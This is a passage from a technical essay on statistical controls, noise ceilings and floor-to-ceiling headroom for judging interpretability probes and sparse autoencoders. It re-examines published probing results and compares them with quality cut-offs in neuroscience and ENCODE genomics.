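If a researcher repeats the measurement on a fixed network with the same prompts and the same trained probe, both standard deviations are zero. Z′ then has a perfect value of 1 for any difference, even one between accuracies of 0.501 and 0.500.

Z′ therefore means something only if the researcher states what changes between repetitions. In the table below, the means are always 0.90 and 0.50, and the standard deviations are invented:

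| Redrawn each time | σp | σn | Z′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Random seed of the probe | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.94 |
| Sample of prompts | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Templates behind the prompts | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

All four values could describe the same probe and network, and the right one depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that the probe detects a property regardless of wording, the last row applies, and the probe fails badly. A gate that requires only "Z′ of at least 0.5 over ten repetitions" would let the researcher choose the second row.

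### What each negative control tests

In a drug screen, the negative control is usually obvious, because it is the same well without the active ingredient. An interpretability experiment has several ingredients, and researchers can randomise any of them:

| What is random | Question the control answers |
|---|---|
| Labels, drawn separately for each example | Could the score be luck? |
| Labels, drawn once for each word | Could the probe have memorised words? |
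| All of the network's weights | Did training contribute to the result? |
| The weights of the layers, but not the embeddings | Did the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| An SAE's feature directions | Does the score depend on learned directions? |
| An SAE's firing patterns | Does the score depend on learned firing patterns? |

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a negative control for probes called a control task. For a part-of-speech probe, they give each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always be tag 14 and "ran" always tag 3. The tags contain no grammar, but a probe can learn them by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

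This comparison makes Belinkov's hypothetical score of 87.8 interpretable. If the same probe scores 85 on random tags, its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 2.8, and memorisation could explain nearly all of its success. If it scores 40 on random tags, its selectivity is 47.8. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In ELMo, an early language model, Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at tagging parts of speech, but those on the second were much more selective.

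Drawing a new random label for every example wouldn't detect memorisation, because the label of "dog" in one sentence wouldn't predict its label in the next. Even a probe that had memorised every training example would perform at chance on new sentences. Control tasks are also suited only to properties of words. Whether a statement is a lie depends on the whole conversation, so giving each word a random label would imitate the real task poorly.

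### The dead salmon

Networks with random weights are a more radical control, and the best-known argument for them comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what the people were feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan.

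Sixteen voxels were significant at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. With so many tests, one would expect about eight by chance, and false positives tend to appear side by side because the processing smooths the image. When the researchers used two standard corrections for multiple comparisons, no significant voxels remained, even after they relaxed the permitted error rate from 0.05 to 0.25. All the major software packages already offered such corrections, but Bennett and colleagues found that only 193 of 260 relevant studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used one.

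*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks, defining a dead salmon as an analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its first example uses BERT, Google's 2018 language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this untrained model and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then tested many components of each layer for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at p < 0.05 without correction for multiple comparisons, and a probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

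A correction for multiple comparisons removes the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe is a harder problem, because its score can be far above chance and survive any such correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore changes the comparison. The researchers run the same analysis on B copies of the network, each with new random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

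where k is the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one. With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get just below 0.05.

The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On film reviews, this time with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random networks, and they beat them by much less than they had beaten a simple baseline.

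The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers randomised the layers of Pythia-160m but kept its trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and a probe after the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the end of the network they outperformed the random layers by about 25 standard deviations. The trained layers therefore do add geographical information, but comparing the last layer only with guessing would also credit them with the information already in the embeddings.

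### Why a random network isn't a dead fish

The analogy is flawed because a random network receives information about its input. The salmon's brain received none about the photographs, so any link between the two had to be spurious. A random network's layers mix the numbers in the embeddings but preserve most of what distinguishes one word from another. If "wonderful" and "dreadful" start with different embeddings, their activations usually still differ after twelve random layers, and a probe can learn to tell them apart.

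A probe that finds parts of speech in a random network has therefore found something real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this, and warns against reading its result to mean that the other layers of BERT lack grammatical information. The control refutes the stronger claim that the probe's score shows what the network learned to compute. The relevant measure of that is how much higher the probe scores on the trained network than on the random ones. The null result on film reviews is also weaker than it sounds. It comes from only 1,000 sentences and from averaging over all the words in each, which discards word order, so it may be due more to the test than to BERT.

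A positive result on a random network is more damaging when the method is meant to find a mechanism. GPT-2 small with random weights can't identify indirect objects, so it has no circuit for that task. If a circuit discovery method returned such a circuit and scored it as faithful, the method or the score would be flawed.

Researchers also have to randomise something the method depends on. One of the less compute-intensive controls in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to rotate the activations at random. This is a sensible test of claims about individual neurons because it mixes the neurons together, but it is useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can learn the rotated direction and get the same score.

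### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

An SAE's encoder determines which features fire on a text and how strongly, and its decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the rebuilt activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built negative controls by randomising one of these halves and training the rest as usual. One control fixes the decoder's directions at random values. Another fixes the encoder's weights at random values, so training can change the encoder only by adjusting the threshold at which each feature fires. A third, softer control lets each decoder direction move during training, but keeps its cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

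The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. These are the average results over three seeds for BatchTopK, a common SAE design:

| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of best single feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
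| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The third column tests whether one feature can identify a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Guessing would score 0.5. The last column tests whether swapping feature values can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying Parisians speak French.

Korznikov and colleagues also used a language model in place of people to test whether the features were understandable. The model wrote a description of each feature, and a second copy used the description to predict which texts would make the feature fire. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% of the time for the one with directions near their random start.

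They conclude that the controls match trained SAEs, and that good scores on these tests therefore don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The conclusion about the tests is sound, but "match" needs qualifying, because the headline comparison takes the best control for each test and no single control does well on all of them. Random directions come close to trained SAEs on concepts but do much worse on editing. The random encoder does badly on descriptions, where only about 30% of its features score above 0.7. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on concepts and 20 of 30 on editing.

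Some of the ties between trained SAEs and controls on editing mean little. The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored only 0.512, so a control could nearly match it without changing any facts.

The concept test has the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. It picks the best of 73,728 features for each concept, and among so many, some will correlate with almost anything, as Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge. A large dictionary can therefore score well without having learned the concept.

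With the trained SAE as the positive control and the best random one as the negative control, Z′ is 0.91 for variance explained and −3.1 for the concept test. The editing test fails outright because the negative control scores higher than the positive one. However, a negative Z′ doesn't show that two groups are the same. On layer 19, the trained SAE scored 0.806 on concepts and the one with random directions scored 0.709. This difference is statistically significant, but Z′ is still about −0.6. A significance test compares averages, while Z′ measures whether single runs separate cleanly, which matters to someone who can do only one run.

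The softest control is also less random than it seems. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a remaining component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, which training can point anywhere. Every feature can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real model feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in a space of this size. Korznikov and colleagues show that a cosine of 0.8 or more with any given feature is practically unreachable, but 0.6 may be enough to be useful. Their follow-up partly answers this objection. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces the reachable cosine to about 0.3, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681.

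### Positive controls for SAEs

A positive control can show whether a better SAE was possible, which negative controls can't. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%, which proves that the features were recoverable and that the other three failed because of their design rather than the data.

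When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the share of features TopK found fell to 43%, and the other designs found 7–9%. TopK's advantage also didn't hold on real activations, where its random controls again came close to the trained version. A method can therefore pass a positive control built from simple artificial data without having the same advantage in practice.

Benchmarks also need controls. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audits the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). On artificial data with 16,384 known features, Chanin includes a perfect SAE, whose directions are the true feature directions, and damaged SAEs with random weights or a shuffled decoder. The audit also includes negative control tasks, which test for features that an SAE of the chosen size has no room to learn.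 A good benchmark should rank the perfect SAE first and the damaged ones last, and should give no credit on the control tasks.

On a real model, an SAE early in its training can serve as the negative control, and a test should score it lower than the same SAE later in training. Two of the six tests failed this check. Both measure how selectively deleting features removes information, and their scores fell as training went on when 500 features were deleted at a time. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either test to evaluate SAEs.

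## The lowest and highest score a dataset allows

Controls show whether a test can separate good cases from bad ones, but a researcher also needs to know the range of scores a dataset allows. Suppose a probe predicts the locations of cities with an R² of 0.6, so it explains 60% of the variance in location. If a program that uses only the spelling of the city names gets 0.55, the activations add very little. If that program gets 0.1 and no method could get more than 0.65, the probe has found nearly everything it could. Neuroscientists have long estimated the top of this range from the noise in their recordings. That approach doesn't work for a fixed network, and it gives no estimate of the bottom of the range.

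### The noise ceiling in neuroscience

Even after researchers average a neuron's responses over many showings of the same picture, some noise remains, and no model can predict it from the picture. The blog post *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives the highest correlation with the data that any model can reach, which neuroscientists call the noise ceiling. The best possible model would predict the true mean response to each picture, and its correlation with the recorded averages would be

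noise ceiling = √(variance of the true means / variance of the recorded averages)

The fraction under the root is the reliability of the recordings, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Nobody knows the true means, so researchers estimate reliability by comparing the recordings with each other. If they showed each picture 50 times, they split the 50 responses at random into two sets of 25, average each set, and correlate the two averages across pictures. Suppose this split-half correlation r is 0.60. It is lower than the reliability of the full data, because an average of 25 responses is noisier than an average of 50. The Spearman–Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published in 1910 for mental tests, corrects for this:

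reliability = 2r / (1 + r) = 1.20 / 1.60 = 0.75

The noise ceiling is then √0.75, or about 0.87. Two sets of recordings are both noisy, and the noise in each lowers their correlation by the same factor. Their correlation is the reliability, so it includes that factor twice. A perfect model has no noise, so its correlation with the recordings includes the factor only once, which makes it the square root of the reliability.

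Leaving out the square root makes models look better than they are. If a model can explain at most 0.75 of the variance, its correlation can be at most √0.75, or about 0.87. A model with a correlation of 0.70 explains 49% of the variance (0.70²) and has reached 81% of the highest possible correlation. Dividing 0.70 by 0.75 instead gives 93%. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* reports that this mistake is the most common way of reading split-half ceilings in the literature.

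The formula also fails when the two halves correlate negatively. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* sets the ceiling to zero in that case.

A ceiling can be wrong even when it is calculated correctly. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) derived what the common estimators measure and checked them on simulated recordings with known ceilings. The split-half method is accurate for long recordings if every repeat contains the same signal and equally strong, independent noise. If the signal changes between repeats, the method counts the change as noise and underestimates the ceiling. This error shrinks as the number of repeats grows. It is likely to be largest when the repeats come from different people, but even one person may respond differently to a picture that has become familiar.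 Noise that several repeats share raises the estimate.

When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a model's score as an interval from the raw score to the score divided by the estimated ceiling, with a maximum of 1. For example, *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues, 2022) used the activations of a speech network to predict brain scans of people listening to audiobooks. In Heschl's gyrus, where the cortex first processes sound, the correlation was 0.214. The paper estimated a ceiling of 0.287 by predicting each listener's scan from the average of the other listeners. This kind of estimate tends to be too low, so the interval would run from 0.21 to 0.75.

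The network at the upper end had already scored 0.192 before training, or 67% of the ceiling. Training raised its score by 0.022, which is only 23% of the 0.095 gap between the untrained network and the ceiling. Comparing a score only with the ceiling can therefore make it look like better evidence than it is.

### Repeated runs of a network

The split-half method gives a ceiling of 1 for the activations of a fixed network. Both halves are identical, so their correlation is 1 and the Spearman–Brown formula gives 2/2 = 1. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) compares image networks with brain scans. It sets the networks' reliability to 1 for this reason, and corrects the scans for noise. A reliability of 1 is correct, but it would be the same for a carefully built dataset as for one with randomly chosen labels.

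The ceiling is again below 1 when something varies between repeats. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) studies which problems a language model gets better at through further training, and treats separate training runs as the repeats. The ceiling is about 0.89 for independent runs and rises to 0.94 when related runs are included, presumably because related runs resemble each other. Repeats that aren't independent can therefore make a dataset look more predictable than it is.

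In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), the variation comes from sampling a model's answers. The paper measures how much irrelevant text in the prompt changes accuracy on each question, using 20 answers with the text and 20 without. The split-half correlation of these changes averages 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. By the formulas above, 0.50 gives a reliability of 0.67 and a ceiling of 0.82. A probe predicting the changes on Humanity's Last Exam from activations could therefore not be expected to correlate with them above 0.82.

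Sometimes both sides of a comparison are noisy. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares people's ratings of images with the predictions of networks trained several times. It calculates the ceiling as √(human reliability × model reliability). Model reliability is the average correlation between a model's separately trained copies.

These ceilings are useful for claims about behaviour that varies between runs or samples. Most probing datasets, however, have fixed labels and a fixed network, and the highest possible score depends on how much information the input contains about the label.

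### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, builds a ceiling on this basis and pairs it with a floor. The researcher has to declare three things: the target T that the probe should predict, the full information I that the network receives, and the restricted information O, a part or simple description of the input that requires none of the computation under study. Then

floor = 1 − (average variance of T that remains once O is known) / (variance of T)

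ceiling = 1 − (average variance of T that remains once I is known) / (variance of T)

headroom = ceiling − floor

normalised score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the highest R² that any predictor could get from O, and the ceiling is the highest that any predictor could get from I. A normalised score of 0 means the probe does no better than the best predictor from O, and 1 means it recovers everything about T that can be predicted from I. A probe's true R² can't exceed the ceiling, because the network computes its activations from I and they can't contain more about T than I does. Recorded brain activity has no such limit, since a brain may hold relevant information that the experimenter never measured. A probe can fall below the floor if the network has discarded part of O or the probe can't read it.

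Garg tested the method on small transformers that combine the results of 32 simulated studies. Each study reports an effect and a sampling variance, which measures the uncertainty due to its limited sample. The true effects also differ from study to study by a hidden amount, the heterogeneity. To weight the studies properly, the network has to infer the heterogeneity from how widely the reported effects scatter. The probe's target is the logarithm of the studies' total precision:

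T = log Σ 1 / (sampling variance + heterogeneity)

Here O is the list of sampling variances, and I adds the reported effects. Because Garg had generated the data from a known rule, the floor and ceiling could be calculated exactly. Garg then changed the data so that most of the uncertainty came from sampling instead of heterogeneity. These are the results for the largest network:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
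|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the shifted data contained much less information about the target. The network still recovered about the same share of what was available, so the fall is not evidence that its representation broke down on unfamiliar data. That share rose from 0.78 to 0.82, which is too small a change to count as an improvement because the share varied by 0.06 to 0.08 between training seeds.

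The network's prediction error rose twelvefold after the shift, and went from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal estimator. Part of this gap may be unavoidable, because the ideal estimator knows the heterogeneity, while the network has to infer it from poorer evidence after the shift. Garg didn't calculate the lowest error possible without knowing the heterogeneity. The probe results show that the network's representation of precision held up, but the network may still have made worse use of it.

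An earlier method, conditional probing, would have suggested the opposite. John Hewitt and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to measure what a layer adds to the word embeddings. They trained one probe on the embeddings and another on the embeddings and the layer together, then took the difference in performance. Garg replaced the embeddings with O, used linear probes throughout, and found that this gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, as if the network had lost about half of its information. But the headroom, estimated with the same linear tools, also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the gain was 95% of the headroom both times. Conditional probing doesn't penalise a layer for discarding something that O already supplies. Dividing its gain by the headroom keeps this advantage and removes the misleading drop.

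### Two ways to lose headroom

Suppose a probe has to predict house prices from written descriptions, where O is the size of the house and the hidden variable is its neighbourhood. If all neighbourhoods cost about the same, size alone predicts the price well and the floor rises towards the ceiling, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity. If prices differ greatly between neighbourhoods but the descriptions give no hint of where a house is, the ceiling falls towards the floor, which Garg calls weak identification.

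Garg proves a limit for each case. With Z as the hidden variable and X as the evidence that I adds to O,

headroom ≤ average of [L² · Var(Z given O)] / Var(T)

headroom ≤ M² · MI(X; Z given O) / (2 · Var(T))

L is the fastest rate at which the target T can change as the hidden variable Z changes, and M is the most T can change over the whole range of Z. MI is mutual information, a measure of how much the evidence X reveals about Z once O is known. If either L or MI is close to zero, there is no headroom, however large the other is.

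The best way to restore headroom depends on whether the ceiling fell or the floor rose. In the simulated studies, headroom shrank by 0.44 because the ceiling fell by 0.36 and the floor rose by 0.08. Choosing cases in which heterogeneity mattered more would have done little to help, because the main problem was that the reported effects no longer revealed the heterogeneity. Including more studies per case would probably have helped more.

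Differences in the floor can also distort comparisons between datasets. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity varies between cells. Here O was the sequencing depth, which determines how precisely each cell was measured. The probe scored 0.81 on one set of human blood cells and 0.57 on another, while depth alone scored 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second. The probe therefore recovered nearly the same share of the headroom on both, 57% and 52%, despite the large difference in raw scores.

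### Four published findings, read again

Garg then computed floors for four well-known claims about what language models, and one model trained on a board game, represent. For the text datasets, O was a simple count of letter sequences and, in two cases, words. Nobody can easily estimate the ceiling for such data, since it depends on knowledge of the world, so Garg set it to 1. The scores in this table are R² for places and accuracy for everything else:

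| Target | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello board, black or white (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board, mine or theirs (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

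The place results come from a 2024 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark probed Llama-2 for the coordinates of named places. A name's spelling is surprisingly informative about the place's location, and some names in the dataset include the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". But the probes on the largest model recovered about three quarters of the headroom for both world and US places, so spelling doesn't explain the result.

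For New York City, by contrast, the largest model's score of 0.36 lies within the 95% interval of the spelling floor (0.29 to 0.37), and the smallest model's score of 0.22 lies below it. Names that contain a borough or a street number could account for both scores. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that larger models did better and suggested that they might form a map of the city, but larger models might equally be better at using those cues. In the original study, probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of their training data, which fits Garg's reading.

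In the board game Othello, placing a disc flips the opponent's discs that it traps. In 2022, Li and colleagues reported that a model trained only on lists of moves, Othello-GPT, represents the state of the board. Garg's restricted information records which player placed a disc on each square and when, but ignores flips. A predictor with this information gets 80% of squares right, while a linear probe for black, white or empty gets 74%:

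(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

The ceiling of 1 is exact here, because the moves fully determine the board. Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the original study used, which may have lowered their scores. But the original study's linear probes scored 0.76 to 0.79, which is also below the floor.

A negative share means only that the probe scored below the floor, which here came from a boosted-tree model, a more flexible predictor than a linear probe. With a linear floor of 0.76, the share is −0.07, and conditional probing gives a gain of −0.001. The linear probe therefore adds nothing to a record of who played where, though it doesn't perform much worse than that record alone.

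The result changes when the probe classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, an encoding that Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2023. A linear probe then gets 99% right and recovers 92% of the headroom. The network apparently stores ownership relative to the player to move. Converting that to black or white requires combining it with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. The claim that the network tracks the board still holds, but the evidence for it comes from the relative encoding.

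Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent whether a statement is true along a single direction. On most of their datasets, wording alone predicts truth little better than chance. The exceptions are the number comparisons, where it scores 0.97 to 0.99. A statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is usually true whatever comes next, so a probe trained and tested on such statements can score almost perfectly without any information about truth.

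Testing on a different dataset removes the cue. A wording classifier trained on number comparisons scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, while probes trained on the same comparisons scored 0.97 on the translations. This contrast is much stronger evidence for a general truth direction than any score within the number datasets.

A transfer can also reverse a cue. A classifier that learned from "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, so its accuracy is 0.00. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 0.07 on this transfer, so it had probably learned much the same cue. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55, close to chance. Garg doesn't calculate a share of headroom when the floor is well below chance, because a probe would get credit merely for avoiding the classifier's mistake.

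In the last case, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) reported accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 for probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98, and each probe's score lay within the classifier's 95% interval. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the wording was supposed to reflect that attribute. But part of the cue was the writing model's style. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. These conversations therefore can't be used to show that Llama-2-Chat represents its users, though it may well do so.

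### A gate on the dataset

The user-attribute dataset would have been a poor test for any probe. Its headroom is between 0.02 and 0.08, so even a perfect probe would have beaten the word classifier by only a few points. A researcher can find this out before extracting any activations, because computing the floor requires only the inputs, the labels and the train/test split.

Garg recommends that studies report the floor, the ceiling and the share of headroom, but sets no minimum. One way to choose a cut-off is to ask how precisely the dataset can measure the share. If the floor and ceiling are known,

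standard error of the share = standard error of the probe's score / headroom

With 600 test conversations, roughly the size of the smallest test set here, an accuracy of 0.95 has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. At a headroom of 0.05, the standard error of the share is 0.18, so if the measured share is 0.5, the true share could easily be 0.2 or 0.8. Narrowing the 95% interval to ±0.1 would require either a headroom of about 0.17 or, at the existing headroom, 7,300 test conversations.

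A complete gate for a test set of this size could therefore require a headroom of at least 0.17. Under that gate, a dataset with less headroom could not be used to support claims about what activations add to O. Adding more conversations would help little, because a slightly better reading of the wording could use up the remaining headroom. It would be better to rewrite the conversations so that the wording doesn't reveal the attribute, or to test on text from another source.

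The user attributes and the number comparisons fail this gate. New York City and both Othello encodings pass it, so a lack of headroom doesn't explain the poor scores for city locations and black or white discs. A dataset that fails for one claim can still support another. The number comparisons are useless for testing probes on the comparisons themselves, but they were good training data for the transfer to translations.

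With the ceiling set to 1, however, the gate can detect only a floor that is too high. It would pass a dataset whose inputs contain almost no information about the target. Wrong labels also lower the ceiling, so the labels should be audited first.

### Choices that move the result

The choice of restricted information is a judgement, and it can decide the outcome. In Othello, Garg also tried a weaker O that contains only the move number and the square's position. This lowers the floor to 0.62 and raises the share of headroom recovered by the linear probe for black or white from −30% to 33%. Both figures are correct, but the 33% measures whether the probe captures more than how full the board is likely to be, while the −30% measures whether it captures flips. The choice mattered less when Garg probed a model for a molecule's orbital energy, where four increasingly detailed descriptions of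 the molecule gave shares between 0.69 and 0.71.

A researcher who picks O after seeing the probe's score can make almost any probe look good or bad. Garg recommends declaring O in advance and, where no single choice is natural, reporting a series of increasingly rich ones. This is sound, but it doesn't settle which of these a gate should use. The most defensible choice is the richest description that still leaves out the computation in the claim, such as disc placement without flips.

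In text datasets, counts of letter sequences identify most place names almost uniquely, so in principle they contain the same information as the input. The floor is low only because a classifier can't learn world geography from the probe's training examples. A larger training set or a better classifier would raise it. The headroom here mostly measures what the language model learned in its own training, and a model that had memorised a list of coordinates would do as well as one with an internal map.

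Errors in estimating the floor and ceiling usually make the probe look better than it is. Fitted predictors tend to fall short of the best possible one, so both estimates come out too low, and either error can inflate the share. In Garg's simulated studies, the exact ceiling on the original data is 0.82, but a linear predictor reaches only 0.63. A linear probe with an R² of 0.60 has recovered 95% of the headroom by the linear estimate and 73% by the exact one. More flexible predictors came close to the exact values, but researchers can check this only when they know how the data were generated. Setting the ceiling to 1 prevents a low ceiling from inflating the share, but makes any positive share too small. An underestimated floor still pushes the share up. For example, if a better predictor based on spelling reached 0.75 for world places, the share would drop from 0.77 to 0.64.

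Even a probe that recovers all of the headroom doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test this in Othello-GPT, a researcher would have to change the activations that mark one disc as the opponent's and check whether the network then predicts the moves that are legal on the altered board.

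## How genomics, electron microscopy and drug analysis set cut-offs

Garg shows how to measure headroom but sets no minimum, and familiar cut-offs such as 0.8 for Krippendorff's alpha or 0.5 for Z′ are largely conventions. Other fields have better ways to choose a cut-off. Genomics researchers calibrate theirs on past experiments, electron microscopists derive one from a model of the noise, and drug regulators base theirs on how large an error the user can tolerate.

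### Calibration on past experiments

ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, is a consortium that maps the working parts of the human genome. Many of its experiments find where a particular protein binds DNA. Researchers fix proteins to the DNA with formaldehyde, shear the DNA into short pieces, and use an antibody to pull out the protein and the DNA attached to it. They sequence those pieces and match each stretch of sequence, called a read, to its place in the genome. Reads pile up where the protein was bound, and a program called a peak caller lists these pile-ups as peaks. Most reads are background even in a good experiment, so researchers also sequence a control sample prepared without the antibody step or with an irrelevant antibody.

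Landt, Marinov and colleagues (2012), in *ChIP-seq guidelines and practices of the ENCODE and modENCODE consortia*, describe quality gates that grew out of more than a thousand such experiments. ENCODE updated its standards in July 2020. The main measures are these:

| Measure | Definition | Which values fail |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundant fraction (NRF) | Distinct positions that reads map to / number of reads | Below 0.8 gets a yellow flag, below 0.5 an orange one |
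| Fraction of reads in peaks (FRiP) | Reads inside peaks / all mapped reads | Below 1% drew scrutiny in 2012; no threshold in 2020 |
| Normalised strand coefficient (NSC) | Height of the fragment-length correlation / background correlation | Below 1.05 (2012) |
| Relative strand correlation (RSC) | Height of the fragment-length correlation / height of the read-length correlation, both above background | Below 0.8 (2012) |
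| Rescue ratio | Agreement of pooled halves / agreement of replicates | Above 2 |
| Self-consistency ratio | Peaks in the better replicate / peaks in the worse one | Above 2 |

NRF measures library complexity, the variety of DNA molecules in the sample. If a laboratory starts with too few molecules and copies them many times, further sequencing mostly rereads the copies. Generating 10,000 prompts from four templates causes much the same problem. A related ENCODE measure is based on the number of positions with exactly one read. According to ENCODE's *Quality Metrics*, it always equals 1.0 if a laboratory has already removed duplicate reads, which makes it uninformative. Both this measure and Z′ on a fixed network can be perfect because the variation they measure is missing.

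The other three measures in the top half of the table concern enrichment, or how far the signal stands out from the background. NSC and RSC use the fact that reads from the two strands of DNA pile up on opposite sides of a binding site, about one fragment length apart. A program slides one strand's read counts along the other's and calculates the correlation at each shift. In a good experiment, the correlation is highest when the shift equals the fragment length. A spurious peak also appears at the read length, because some parts of the genome are easier to map reads to than others. RSC compares the two peaks, so a value well below 1 suggests that the spurious one dominates.

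Landt and colleagues say that the thresholds came from the experience of the groups producing the data and balance quality against "practical attainability". In their survey, 787 of 1,052 datasets had a FRiP of at least 1%. A cut-off chosen this way identifies unusual datasets, but some of those are sound. For example, the protein ZNF274 has so few binding sites that even a successful experiment on it falls below 1%.

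Calibrated cut-offs also differ between sources. For NSC, Landt and colleagues used 1.05, while ENCODE automatically marked a dataset as having low signal if NSC was below 1.09 and RSC below 0.9, according to its 2014 page. *Automated quality control and reproducible peak calling for transcription factor ChIP-seq data*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, describes NSC values below 1.1 as typical of low enrichment in human data, based on an analysis of control samples. The differences are small, but 1.10 is twice as far as 1.05 from the lowest possible NSC, which is 1.

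Control samples are useful for setting a cut-off only if they lack the signal. Marinov, Kundaje and colleagues (2013), in *Large-Scale Quality Analysis of Published ChIP-seq Data*, applied ENCODE's measures to 917 published datasets and 292 controls from outside the project. They rated 55% of the datasets as highly successful, about 25% as intermediate and 20% as poor. However, about a third of the studies had controls whose reads clustered to a degree expected only in successful experiments. A cut-off set just above those controls would reject many good datasets.

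### The irreproducible discovery rate

ENCODE requires at least two biological replicates, meaning experiments on separately grown cells or separate tissue samples. Its original test of agreement compared the replicates' lists of peaks and required, for example, that 80% of the top 40% of peaks in one list appear in the other. The result depended on where each list was cut off, and strict thresholds tend to make replicates look more consistent.

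*Measuring Reproducibility of High-Throughput Experiments* (Li, Brown and colleagues, 2011) replaced this with the irreproducible discovery rate (IDR). The idea is that real peaks should rank high in both replicates and in much the same order, while noise should rank low and in no consistent order. The signal therefore ends roughly where the two rankings stop agreeing.

The calculation starts with a deliberately permissive peak caller, because the method needs noise as well as signal. For ENCODE data, Lee, Jung and colleagues call 150,000 to 300,000 peaks per replicate. They pair peaks that overlap by at least one DNA base and rank them separately in each replicate. The method uses only the ranks, so the scores can be on any scale.

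The model then treats the pairs as a mixture of two groups. Each pair has two hidden scores, one per replicate, which the model infers from the ranks. In the irreproducible group, which makes up a share π₀ of the pairs, these scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and are independent of each other. In the reproducible group, with share π₁, they have a higher mean and are usually correlated. An iterative procedure estimates the shares, the mean, the spread and the correlation from the data. For each pair of peaks,

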